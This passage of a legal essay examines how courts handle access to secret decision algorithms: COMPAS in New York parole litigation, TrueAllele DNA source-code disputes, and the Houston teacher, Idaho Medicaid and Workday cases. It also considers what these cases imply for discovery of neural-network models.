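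Northpointe had a better argument, which the opinion addresses only briefly. The test covers scientific research on the same subject as well as competition, and Rudin researched exactly this subject. She had promoted public alternatives to COMPAS and tried to uncover its formula. McCarthy answered that Rudin's case for openness did not depend on what the secret numbers were, and that Rudin could keep making it without using them. McCarthy also barred Rudin from using the material in any other project.

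McCarthy found it hard to imagine anyone accidentally disclosing a set of specific values. Deliberate disclosure would breach a court order, ruin Rudin's reputation and gain her little. If it happened anyway, the harm would be financial, and a court could usually repair it with damages or an injunction. McCarthy found Rudin's public remarks "troubling", but did not accept her low opinion of the company as evidence that she planned to break a promise made under oath.

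She weighed these risks against the hardship to the prisoners. Their claim centred on how much risk COMPAS assigns to particular ages, and Rudin had confirmed that nothing Northpointe had produced so far showed this.

Northpointe replied that other experts could do the work, and cited a California decision allowing access only to an expert with unique experience. McCarthy read that decision as covering experts with ties to competitors. She doubted that many people combined Rudin's knowledge of machine learning with her work on criminal justice. Even if the lawyers found such a person, they would have to start again after consulting Rudin for months.

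On 28 September 2021 she rejected the attempt to keep Rudin out but granted Northpointe further protection. She told the two sides and the company to draft an order with at least these terms:

- All the existing protective orders bind Rudin.
- She may discuss the material only with people those orders already allow to see it.
- Northpointe supplies it on paper, and the lawyers return it when the case ends.
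- She may not "copy, scan or otherwise duplicate or manipulate" it.
- She must destroy her notes at the end, and the lawyers must certify that she has.
- She may not use the information for anything except this case.

Rudin had offered to keep the files on a password-protected computer and delete them afterwards, which would have let her run calculations. Paper is good enough for a regression formula, which may fit on a page or two, but it is poorly suited to the norm-group data, because a statistician who can't scan or manipulate a large set of records can do little more than read them. The final order may have been more practical, since McCarthy left the parties to draft it.

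### Seven months with models the lawyers could not read

The prisoners' lawyers had been entitled to read the models since February. McCarthy accepted that this access was "useless" to them without someone with the technical training.

A weight in the COMPAS models can look negligible to a lawyer and still change a prediction substantially. Northpointe has described COMPAS as logistic regression, in which the weighted sum of the inputs is the logarithm of the odds of reoffending. Suppose the weight on age at first arrest is −0.07. Take two prisoners, both aged 40 and alike in every other input, one first arrested at 33 and the other at 13. The second man's sum is 20 × 0.07 = 1.4 higher, which multiplies his odds by e^1.4, or about 4. If the model gives the first man a 10% chance of reoffending, it gives the second about 31%.

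An expert would also have to check whether the software transforms age before weighting it, as Northpointe has hinted. If it does, the calculation above is wrong. Converting the result into a score from 1 to 10 requires the norm-group data, since the same result can rank high in one comparison group and low in another. In this case, the expert would also need the data to check how many people in the group committed murder as children and then spent decades in prison. If there are few, Northpointe had little basis for predicting what such people do after release.

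With all of this and Delima's form, an expert could have recalculated his score and shown how many points came from his age. That would fully explain the score but leave the legal question open. People first arrested very young may well reoffend more often on average, and the court would still have to decide whether the Board may count that average against someone who has a right to show that he has changed.

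Examining the COMPAS models would explain little about why the Board kept most of the plaintiffs in prison. One panel praised Lawrence Bartley's "overall low COMPAS score" but still refused him parole. In November 2021 the Board's chairwoman, Tina Stanford, testified that victims' opposition to release sometimes counted for more than a prisoner's maturity, and that the Board's practice was not to reveal such opposition in its written decisions. Her testimony appears in a separate 2022 *Opinion & Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, which made the Board hand over the victims' statements. In those cases, the lawyers learned the missing reason by questioning the commissioners under oath.

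### Settlement talks and no public analysis

Eight months after McCarthy's ruling, the prisoners filed the fourth version of their complaint. They still called COMPAS "a black box" and alleged only "on information and belief" that the tool sometimes treats youth as an aggravating factor. Lawyers use that phrase for things they believe but can't yet assert from knowledge. Rudin may not have finished her analysis, or may not have found what the prisoners hoped for. She may equally have found it, but the protective order kept the contents of the models out of public filings. Delima, the only plaintiff with a high score, was no longer among those named. The prisoners relied instead on Demetrius Bennett, who had committed his crime at 15 and had a medium score for felony violence in 2013.

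In February 2023 the court declined to certify the class for the time being and ordered both sides to discuss a settlement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*. The parties were in mediation that May. The Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing, with no relief granted. No analysis of the disclosed models appears to be public, and no court has ruled on whether COMPAS penalises youth.

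The Board itself then moved. In July 2025 its members voted unanimously to propose a rule giving "great weight" to the characteristics of youth, as Gavin (2025), in *State Parole Board Would Consider Brain Development in Release of Minors*, reported. The corrections department wrote that the rule would help to settle the lawsuit, according to WSHU's *NY state proposes new rule that could make parole easier* (2025). (WSHU also reported that Briccetti had found the existing process unconstitutional in 2019, when he had only refused to dismiss the claim.)

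The proposal concerns how commissioners think about youth, and WSHU's account of it does not mention COMPAS. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025), at New York University, supported it that October but worried about the emphasis on maturity. Someone sentenced to nine years to life could face the Board at 26 or younger, and commissioners might count his immaturity against him. The prisoners had made a similar complaint about the COMPAS formula.

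### From a regression to a neural network

Much of McCarthy's reasoning would apply to a language model. A federal court can order a provider that isn't a party to the lawsuit to produce its model, and the provider can't exclude an expert merely because she is a critic. But Rudin was an academic with no ties to Northpointe's competitors. Many of the people who know how to trace a decision through a large network work for AI developers or advise them, and the concern about competitive decisions would rule them out. A court might have to find an expert at a university or appoint a neutral one.

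The risk of accidental disclosure would also be different for a neural network. Nobody can memorize a billion weights, so McCarthy's point about specific values applies even more strongly. But an expert could easily remember an unusual design choice or training method, which a competitor might want almost as much. A stolen copy of the weights would do more damage than a leaked regression formula.

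The restrictions McCarthy chose would not work for a neural network. Printing a billion weights at a thousand to the page would take a million pages, and an expert couldn't run a printed network on an application. She also couldn't do activation patching under an order that forbids manipulating the material. She would need a working copy on a secure machine, or an interface that allows the same operations, and the court would have to supervise what she did with the network as well as what she took away.

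A provider could also dispute the need for access more convincingly than Northpointe did. McCarthy could be confident that the regression models would show how COMPAS weighs age, because a regression has an explicit weight for each input. With a large network, even the developer's researchers often can't explain an output, as Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. A provider could argue that disclosure would risk its most valuable asset for an experiment that would probably fail. The applicant's best reply may be to ask for less, such as a test of whether one feature, like a postcode, affected a particular refusal.

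Confidentiality has the same drawback for either kind of model. The COMPAS models probably could not have been obtained without it, and accepting it made sense for the lawyers, since they could argue from what Rudin found. But the order kept the prisoners themselves from learning how their scores work. According to the complaint, the Board does not let lawyers appear at parole interviews, so a prisoner who wants to dispute his score must do it himself, without that knowledge. It is also unclear how far sealed evidence can support a public judgment. In the dispute over victims' statements, the Board argued that material for attorneys' eyes only would be unusable at trial. The court replied that evidence need not be admissible for a party to obtain it in discovery, and did not address the question further.

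Defendants in Wisconsin and Michigan, whose judges see scores from the same company, learned nothing from the disclosure and would have to go to court themselves to get the models. If Rudin read the models, she could find out whether her published conjecture about the age curve was right, but the order would forbid her to reveal the answer.

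## The TrueAllele cases: 24 disputes over source code

Criminal defendants have usually had less success than the prisoners in *Flores*, even when a secret program supplied the main evidence against them. The best-documented group of such disputes concerns TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. The defendants asked for its *source code*, the program's human-readable text, but Cybergenetics treats all 170,000 lines as a trade secret.

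### What TrueAllele calculates

Forensic labs compare DNA at a standard set of locations, each called a *locus*. A person has two variants, or *alleles*, at each locus, one from each parent, and labs give every allele a number. When several people have touched a gun, a swab from it may show three or more alleles at one locus, and an analyst has to work out who could have contributed which. Suppose the owner and one other person touched the gun, and the swab shows alleles 10, 12 and 14. The owner has 10 and 12, so the other person must have a 14, paired with a 10, a 12 or a second 14. If each of these alleles makes up a tenth of all alleles in the population, the probability that a random person has such a pair is 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the other person was a suspect with alleles 12 and 14, the swab would be certain to show this result.

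The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unrelated person did instead. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Juries hear enormous numbers because the ratios for independent loci are multiplied together. Ten such loci, each with a ratio of 20, would give 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

Real samples are harder to interpret because some alleles fail to show up, contamination adds others, and often nobody knows how many people contributed. TrueAllele uses a statistical model to weigh the possible combinations and produces one ratio for the whole sample, which measures how strongly the DNA supports one explanation over the other. The ratio is not the probability that the suspect left the DNA, let alone that he is guilty.

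### Twenty-one refusals

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies 24 proceedings in which the two sides disputed access to TrueAllele's source code. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

American courts use different tests for scientific evidence. Under the *Frye* test, a judge asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. Under *Daubert*, the judge assesses reliability more directly, and considers whether anyone can test the method and what its error rate is. Cen and colleagues found little sign that *Daubert* is more favourable to defendants who want to examine a program, although these criteria might suggest that it would be.

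| Test for scientific evidence | Courts | Code not ordered | Code ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frye* | State | 12 | 1 |
| *Harper* (similar to *Frye*) | Georgia | 4 | 0 |
| *Spencer* (a hybrid) | Virginia | 2 | 1 |
| *Daubert* | State | 3 | 0 |
| *Daubert* | Federal | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 21 | 3 |

The 21 courts did not all refuse the same thing. Cybergenetics' own list, *TrueAllele® Source Code*, has 23 disputes and leaves out the federal case the company lost. For eight of the 23, the list gives only rulings on whether to admit TrueAllele's results. A judge can find the program reliable enough for a jury without seeing its code and without deciding whether the defence may see it.

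The three orders for disclosure came between 2019 and 2021. Cen and colleagues suggest that any trend is over time rather than between tests, but any move towards disclosure doesn't seem to have lasted. The company's list includes a refusal to order disclosure in Pennsylvania in October 2021, and in March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld another refusal, which the survey's federal row appears to omit.

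### Chubbs: the method was enough

In 2012, police in Long Beach, California, arrested Martell Chubbs for the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old. A private lab reported that his DNA matched a profile from the victim's body, and that about one in 10,000 African Americans share that profile. Prosecutors then sent the sample to Cybergenetics, which reported that a match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. His lawyer said the DNA was the only evidence against him and asked for the source code to find out why the two figures differed so much.

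The trial judge ordered disclosure and was willing to grant a protective order. Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and wrote TrueAllele, brought an encrypted copy to court, but the prosecutors refused to hand it over, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele results. The California Court of Appeal reversed the order in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*.

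The appeal judges took their test from a civil case involving the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone. Someone who wants access to a trade secret must first make a "particularized showing" that it is relevant and necessary to the case. If they do, the owner must explain why a protective order would not be enough protection. The defence expert, Allan Jamieson, had sworn that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but he hadn't said how he would use it or what it might reveal. Chubbs's lawyer already had patents, articles and manuals describing the method, and the court treated the fact that she evidently understood them as a sign that she didn't need the code. Since Chubbs failed at this first step, the court never considered whether a protective order would have protected the secret.

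Cen and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a "Catch-22", because a defendant needs information about the program to justify a request for such information. Their criticism is fair, but Jamieson's declaration was also thin. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so a jury never heard the evidence.

### Pickett: who wrote the validation studies

Six years later, a New Jersey court also required a particularized need and found one. Police had arrested Corey Pickett after a shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Conventional DNA testing linked him to a ski mask. The samples from the guns were too poor for that method, but TrueAllele linked him to one of the guns.

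In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled that Pickett could have TrueAllele's source code under a protective order, along with design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. It said trial courts should weigh whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the secret, and anything particular to the case. Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had written a 24-page declaration setting out what he wanted and how he would examine and test it, whereas Jamieson had offered nothing comparable in *Chubbs*.

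The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies, in which researchers ran TrueAllele on DNA samples to see how well it performed. The judges noted that Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both had conducted all 36. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and was acknowledged in the seventh for his guidance. None of the 36 examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

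Earlier courts had relied heavily on Perlin's testimony and these studies. A Pennsylvania appeals court accepted them in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), when there were two published studies, both by Perlin and his co-authors. Later courts cited *Foley* without looking much further. The New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards".

The judges also explained why TrueAllele is harder to check than a breathalyser. A lab can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, because it depends on the model's assumptions. The judges concluded that the closest substitute was to check that the program did what its designers said it did. This is persuasive for the exact size of a ratio, but researchers can still mix DNA from known people and see whether the program picks out the right ones, as most validation studies do.

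### A published method and the program that carries it out

The best evidence for reviewing source code came from another program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). New York City's medical examiner had developed FST and used it in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the city to disclose FST's code to the defence in one case. Adams read it and found a step that removed some loci from the calculation. According to the New Jersey court, neither the articles about FST nor its validation documents mentioned this step, and the program didn't alert users when it happened.

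FST dropped a locus when the frequencies of the sample's alleles there added up to more than 0.97. When the alleles are that common, nearly anyone could have contributed, so the locus is usually uninformative. By the simple calculation used earlier, a suspect whose alleles all appear in the sample would have a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.97², or about 1.06, so leaving the locus out would change almost nothing. But the locus matters if the suspect has a rare allele that the sample lacks. He could have contributed only if that allele failed to show up, so the locus is evidence in his favour, with a ratio of, say, 0.2. If his other loci give a combined ratio of 400, the published method produces 400 × 0.2 = 80, while a program that skips the locus reports 400.

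Experts still disagree about how much this mattered. The defence experts Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews told the New Jersey court that the step tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. John Buckleton, who created the rival program STRmix, and his co-authors called it "minor and largely innocuous". They said that testing had "rediscovered" it, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. The example above suggests that both sides could be right, since the step harms only a few suspects. It also matters that Adams had found the step by reading the code before Buckleton's team found it through testing.

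The New Jersey judges' other example, STRmix, is weaker. They wrote that reviewers of its code had found false results in sixty cases, but in a footnote they cited a newspaper report that the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same. They also conceded that testing had found STRmix's errors first. In a notice that February, STRmix (2021) called some statements about it in the *Pickett* briefs incorrect.

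FST shows why the reasoning in *Chubbs* was mistaken on one important point. A method such as "multiply the ratios for all loci" leaves the programmer to decide how to treat faint signals, rare alleles and missing data. Many programs fit that description, so a defendant who has read every article about the method still doesn't know which one produced the evidence. Slides by Cybergenetics (2022) show how much such decisions can matter. The company ran nine methods on the DNA data from *Chubbs* and got ratios from about ten thousand to more than a quintillion. All of them pointed towards Chubbs, but two versions of one program, LikeLTD, differed by a factor of more than 1,600.

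Validation studies can miss an undocumented step if none of the test samples triggers it. They can also go out of date. The campaign group Upturn told the New Jersey court that Cybergenetics had analysed Pickett's samples with a version of TrueAllele newer than any tested in the studies.

The gap between method and program is wider for a neural network. Two developers who follow the same published training procedure will get different weights, and their models may decide the same loan application differently. The argument for access in *Pickett* applies even more strongly to neural networks, though an expert would need the weights as well as the source code.

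### Ellis: inspection without a public result

Three weeks after *Pickett*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania refused to cancel a subpoena for TrueAllele's code in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). Prosecutors in Pittsburgh had charged Ellis over a handgun that police found in a car, and TrueAllele gave a ratio of 21.4 trillion for his DNA. Judge Donetta Ambrose wrote that the DNA was undeniably central to the case and that she found *Pickett* persuasive, though it did not bind her. She told the two sides to agree on a protective order. *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Graham, Attaran and Matthews, 2022) reports that the order covered much more than source code.

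The disclosure orders in *Ellis* and *Pickett* left open how the defence experts could examine the code. Both defence teams learned that they would get it on a read-only iPad and could take notes only with pen and paper, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). They objected and won an electronic copy that they could run and test.

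Ellis later pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on his experts' findings. One of those experts went on to testify for Hunter Anderson, whom federal prosecutors had charged over another gun. TrueAllele's ratio for Anderson was 11.5 trillion, and the trial judge refused him the source code. In March 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that refusal in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026).

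Heimdahl and Matthews had estimated in *Ellis* that software averages six flaws per thousand lines, which would mean about a thousand flaws in TrueAllele. Anderson's lawyers used the same average. Bove called the argument speculation and pointed out that the expert from *Ellis* had described no specific flaw from his review of the code. Anderson had not asked for permission to use material from that review, which was still under the *Ellis* protective order. As with Rudin in *Flores*, outsiders can't tell whether the expert found nothing serious or found something he wasn't free to mention. With FST, the judge eventually lifted the protective order and the news organisation ProPublica published the code, so anyone could check the disputed step.

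Anderson received far more than Chubbs had. His lawyers had access to TrueAllele's algorithm, a computer running the program, about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it on, and a log of changes and bug fixes. Cybergenetics had also run the data through five programs by other developers and got similar ratios. Bove considered this enough because the question under *Daubert* is whether a method can be tested, and Anderson's experts could have tested it. The agreement among the six programs is good evidence that no bug in TrueAllele created the match. The government expert's estimated error rate of one in 146 trillion is much less convincing, because nobody could run enough tests to check it directly.

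The prosecution now had 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and Perlin had helped to write seven of those eight. The New Jersey judges had treated much the same pattern as a reason to let someone independent examine the code. Bove thought it mattered little because anonymous scientists had reviewed the papers, and said that lawyers could raise it in cross-examination. The two courts also disagreed about which experts' opinions counted. The New Jersey court included computer scientists, who expect someone to check a program's code, while Bove counted only specialists in forensic DNA.

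*Anderson* makes it much harder to exclude TrueAllele's results in federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but it may not prevent another order like the one in *Ellis*. Bove wrote that *Daubert* "is not a criminal discovery device", and noted that his court had never reviewed Ambrose's discovery ruling.

### Cross-examining the programmer

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The trial judge in *Chubbs* had relied on this right, but the appeal court held that it didn't entitle a defendant to privileged information before trial.

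In *People v. Wakefield* (2019), a New York appeals court accepted that TrueAllele's report was "testimonial", the kind of statement that triggers a defendant's right to confront witnesses at trial. It held that Perlin, rather than the program, had made the statement. Because Perlin was available for cross-examination, the court found that John Wakefield's right was intact. New York's highest court also ruled against Wakefield in 2022, and Bove cites that decision in support of withholding the code.

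This answer identifies a human witness, but it doesn't help much with an error the witness doesn't know about. Perlin can defend TrueAllele's design under oath, but he can't recalculate a trillion-to-one ratio in the witness box, and a lawyer without the code has little to contradict him with. For a language model, it would be hard even to find someone in Perlin's position, because no programmer chose the weights and hundreds of people may have worked on the training.

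### Should the privilege exist in criminal cases?

The law professor Rebecca Wexler made the best-known argument against the privilege in a 2018 article, *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*. She argues that courts should not recognise it in criminal cases. Defendants already have to show that evidence is relevant, and a protective order can keep that evidence from competitors, so she thinks the privilege does harm without protecting anything that needs it. In *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty*, Michaels (2023) draws on Wexler's finding that developers have resisted even subpoenas that offered a protective order and sealed files. Wexler also found that courts have tended to assume that whatever a defendant's expert sees will eventually reach a competitor.

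To justify secrecy, Perlin told the court in *Chubbs* that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele and licensed it to crime labs for $60,000. By his count, at least ten other groups have developed similar software, and anyone can copy source code. The court in *Foley* agreed that nobody could sell TrueAllele if it were available for free. That would be a good reason not to publish the code, but Pickett and Ellis were asking to inspect it confidentially. The makers of STRmix, a commercial competitor, have never claimed trade secrecy in court, according to *Forensic Magazine*.

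Leaks are a more serious concern, because some of the few people who understand this kind of software also write it. One of the consultants who advised Chubbs's lawyer to request the code had helped to develop a similar program. Pickett's lawyers proposed to address this by barring anyone with a financial interest in competing software, much as the judge in *Flores* asked whether Rudin worked for a rival.

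Finally, Perlin argues that access to the source code is unnecessary because running a program shows whether it works. "Lawyers read, scientists test," he told Forensic Magazine. The five other programs in *Anderson* support this argument, but FST counts against it.

Abolishing the privilege would probably change fewer outcomes than Wexler's argument implies. The court in *Chubbs* refused to order disclosure because it saw no need for the code, and a judge could refuse for the same reason under ordinary rules of relevance, although the defence would have less to prove. Bove's reasoning didn't depend on the privilege. New Jersey has a statutory trade-secret privilege, with an exception where it would "work injustice", and its court still ordered disclosure. The outcome depends largely on whether judges believe that a program can differ from its description.

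### How patent courts inspect source code

Competitors routinely read each other's code in patent lawsuits. A company that suspects a rival of using its invention usually has to examine the rival's software to prove it. In one dispute between Apple and Samsung, the court remarked that engineers "howl at the notion" of showing their code to a fierce competitor, but said that the defendant must produce it. Court orders in these cases commonly require the other side to read the code on a computer with no network connection while the owner's staff watch. In one case that Michaels cites, any party that broke the order would have had to drop its claims.

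Michaels finds it perverse that courts protect secrets more in criminal cases than in civil ones, since a criminal defendant may go to prison and has no business that could use the secrets. The comparison is convincing about the risk of leaks, but Michaels weakens it by adding that AI tools are hard to recreate even after inspection. That would not be true for anyone who left with a copy of a model's weights.

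Cybergenetics' own offers show how far its terms were from patent practice. In *Chubbs*, Perlin said the company had never shown the code to any outsider. By the time of *Pickett*, it was offering a supervised inspection, at first under these conditions:

- The expert could take only handwritten notes and had to hand them over afterwards.
- The expert could not compile or run the code.
- Any breach, even a careless one, would cost $1 million automatically.

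The company later let the expert keep the notes, and prosecutors offered to host the inspection at their office, but the terms still included an automatic penalty and limited the expert to pen and paper. Perlin had estimated that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The New Jersey judges cited his estimate as a reason why reading it on a screen was not enough. They contrasted the company's terms with the model order that federal courts in northern California use for patent cases, which lets experts print parts of the code and sets no financial penalty. Someone who breaks a court order can already face punishment for contempt.

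The patent comparison is weak in one respect, because a defence expert looking for unknown errors has no patent to narrow the search and may have to examine the whole program. In a patent case, one expert uses the patent to identify the function that matters, and a second reviews only that part of the code. A Washington trial judge, Spearman, described this process in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, the 2017 ruling that refused a defendant TrueAllele's code. The bug reports and change logs that the New Jersey court added to its order help narrow the search, because they show where the programmers have already found mistakes.

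## Houston, Idaho and Workday: when the user and the maker of a system differ

In a civil lawsuit, a federal court can require each side to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". An employer that rents a system may truthfully answer that the vendor has the code, and the vendor may answer that the records belong to the employer. In two of the four cases below, this split between user and vendor kept evidence from the people challenging a decision. The disputes went differently in the other two, where the same organisation or corporate group both made and used the system.

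| Case | Defendant | Maker of the system | What the challengers could not get | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers | School district | SAS, not a party | Full code and data behind the scores | Trade secret, not in the district's possession |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | Idaho's Medicaid agency | The agency itself | A questionnaire to use at hearings | A publisher's copyright and confidentiality |
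| *Mobley v. Workday* | Workday | Workday | Employers' applicant data, Workday's bias tests | No control over the data, attorney-client privilege |
| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | UnitedHealth and naviHealth | naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company | Data, rules and source code | Not relevant to the contract claims |

### Houston: scores that nobody in the district could check

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly with EVAAS (Educational Value-Added Assessment System), software from SAS that estimates how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In 2014, the Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued the district but not SAS.

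When the teachers asked for the algorithms, the district replied that they were trade secrets "not in the custody, control, or possession of the District". The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) confirms that SAS had refused to show the algorithms to the district too. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them.

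The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. He evidently did not have everything, since he testified that EVAAS would remain a "black box" without its equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith also found that the code alone would not be enough, because each score depended on the data for all the other teachers.

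EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's pupils with the average for their grade or course. It divides the difference by its margin of error and assigns one of five ratings. A result below −2 is rated "well below". Suppose only three teachers are being compared and the margin of error is 1 for each, so a teacher's score is simply the progress of their own pupils minus the average for all three. Now suppose someone typed 8 for teacher A when the correct figure was 2.

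| Teacher | Progress on file | Score and rating | Correct progress | Correct score and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +3, well above | 2 | −1, no detectable difference |
| B | 5 | 0, no detectable difference | 5 | +2, well above |
| C | 2 | −3, well below | 2 | −1, no detectable difference |
| Average | 5 | | 3 | |

The mistake puts C in the lowest band, although everything in C's own file is correct. If the district gave C the formula and the average of 5, C could recalculate the score but would get −3 again, and could find the mistake only by seeing A's records.

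In a group of 3,000 teachers, the same error would move the average by 0.002 points, enough to change a rating only for someone almost exactly on a boundary. A faulty batch of test results could affect many more teachers. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores.

Any system that ranks people against each other has this problem, however it calculates the scores. The problem doesn't arise when a language model assesses loan applications one at a time. The model's output depends on its weights, the application, the lender's instructions and any random choices the software makes, so an expert with all of these can repeat the decision.

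Smith relied on a 1982 appeal decision about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, and the appeal court held that the controllers should have had a chance to test them and that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. The school district objected that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed but said those secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. He wrote that when a public agency bases such important decisions on an algorithm too secret to allow due process, the proper remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade ...".

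Smith never had to impose the remedy that sentence describes. He only refused to dismiss the due-process claim before trial, and he rejected the teachers' other claims, including one that EVAAS was irrational. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

The district stopped using EVAAS in 2016 and settled the lawsuit in 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. The agreement doesn't explain any past scores. The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

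### Idaho: the weights, the constant and the data

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare built its own tool to set yearly Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. According to the legal database Midpage, the department changed the tool's weights, variables and starting figure in July 2011, and sent people notices that gave only their new budget. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleged that some budgets had fallen by as much as 42%, and that the department called its methods "secrets".

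The federal court in Idaho issued an injunction that restored the old budgets while the case continued. The injunction also required the department to let people copy the documents it used to calculate a budget. A later partial settlement gave the public a right to inspect and copy the department's budget methods, models and tools. No outside vendor owned the formula, so the department could not say that someone else had it.

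The formula turned out to be simple. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes a woman called K.C., whose budget started from a constant of $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94 before further adjustments. These amounts show how much each answer affected her budget, information that Loomis could not get about his COMPAS score.

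The data was the greater embarrassment. The department had started with 3,512 people's records from 2009 and 2010, and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. In the end, the statistical software used only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. (The court put the loss at 66%, apparently counting only from the records left after the first cull.)

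The department argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. That may have been a large enough number, but the missing records were not a random selection. The department's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented because of a change in record-keeping. Chief Judge Lynn Winmill added that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too.

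Department staff estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to between 10% and 15% of people, but they had never checked this. They had also not recalculated the tool's weights each year, although they knew this was necessary. Employees raised 62% of the individual budgets they reconsidered. This probably overstates the tool's overall error rate, because people with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

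The lawyers could not have learned any of this from the weights alone. The weights show that K.C.'s age cost her $3,190.68, but not whether that amount was reasonable. The lawyers needed outside-the-box access, described in the opening section, which here meant the records behind the formula and sworn testimony from the people who had built it. Getting this access was also expensive. Winmill awarded the lawyers $400,234.26 in interim fees for more than four years of work, and called their understanding of the tool crucial to the arguments they had won.

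The judge ruled that the unreliable tool deprived people of benefits arbitrarily and so violated due process. The department had 90 days to file plans for improving and testing the tool and for making the appeal process fairer.

Even if anyone could recalculate a person's budget exactly, the reasons for it might remain unclear. An assessor visited each person and recorded, for example, whether they needed "assistance" or "total support" with using the toilet. The software budgeted less for "assistance". Someone whose rating had changed could see how the change affected their budget, but not necessarily why the assessor had made it. Winmill rejected the department's third proposed notice because an assessor could tick a box saying they had "verified" a change without explaining how.

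One part of the public tool was still secret, a 20-page questionnaire that assessors used. Its private publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, claimed that copying would cause it substantial losses and let people prepare their answers. The department allowed people to look at their scored booklets but not to copy the questions or use the booklets at an appeal hearing. Winmill found that these limits made errors impossible to prove, and suggested a protective order covering only the relevant pages. Idaho later considered a replacement whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. In 2023 another judge held that an unconditional ban "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023).

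### Workday: the maker has the data but does not control it

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and every application failed. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024. She let him argue that the tools had a *disparate impact*, meaning they rejected a protected group more often even if nobody intended it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she pointed to the number of rejections and their timing, as some had arrived outside business hours, within an hour of his applying. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

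A statistician can find evidence of disparate impact without looking inside the model. If a tool lets through 20% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones, the applicants' ages and results are enough to show the gap. But Mobley needs this data for a large number of people, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) records Workday's answer that it did not own the "applicant flow data" he had requested.

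On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce its customers' data. Under Workday's standard contract, customers own their content, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The contract also lets Workday release that content under a court order, and the plaintiffs argued that this gave Workday control of the data. Beeler disagreed, because control means a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that when the plaintiffs subpoenaed employers, some told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work out a solution together.

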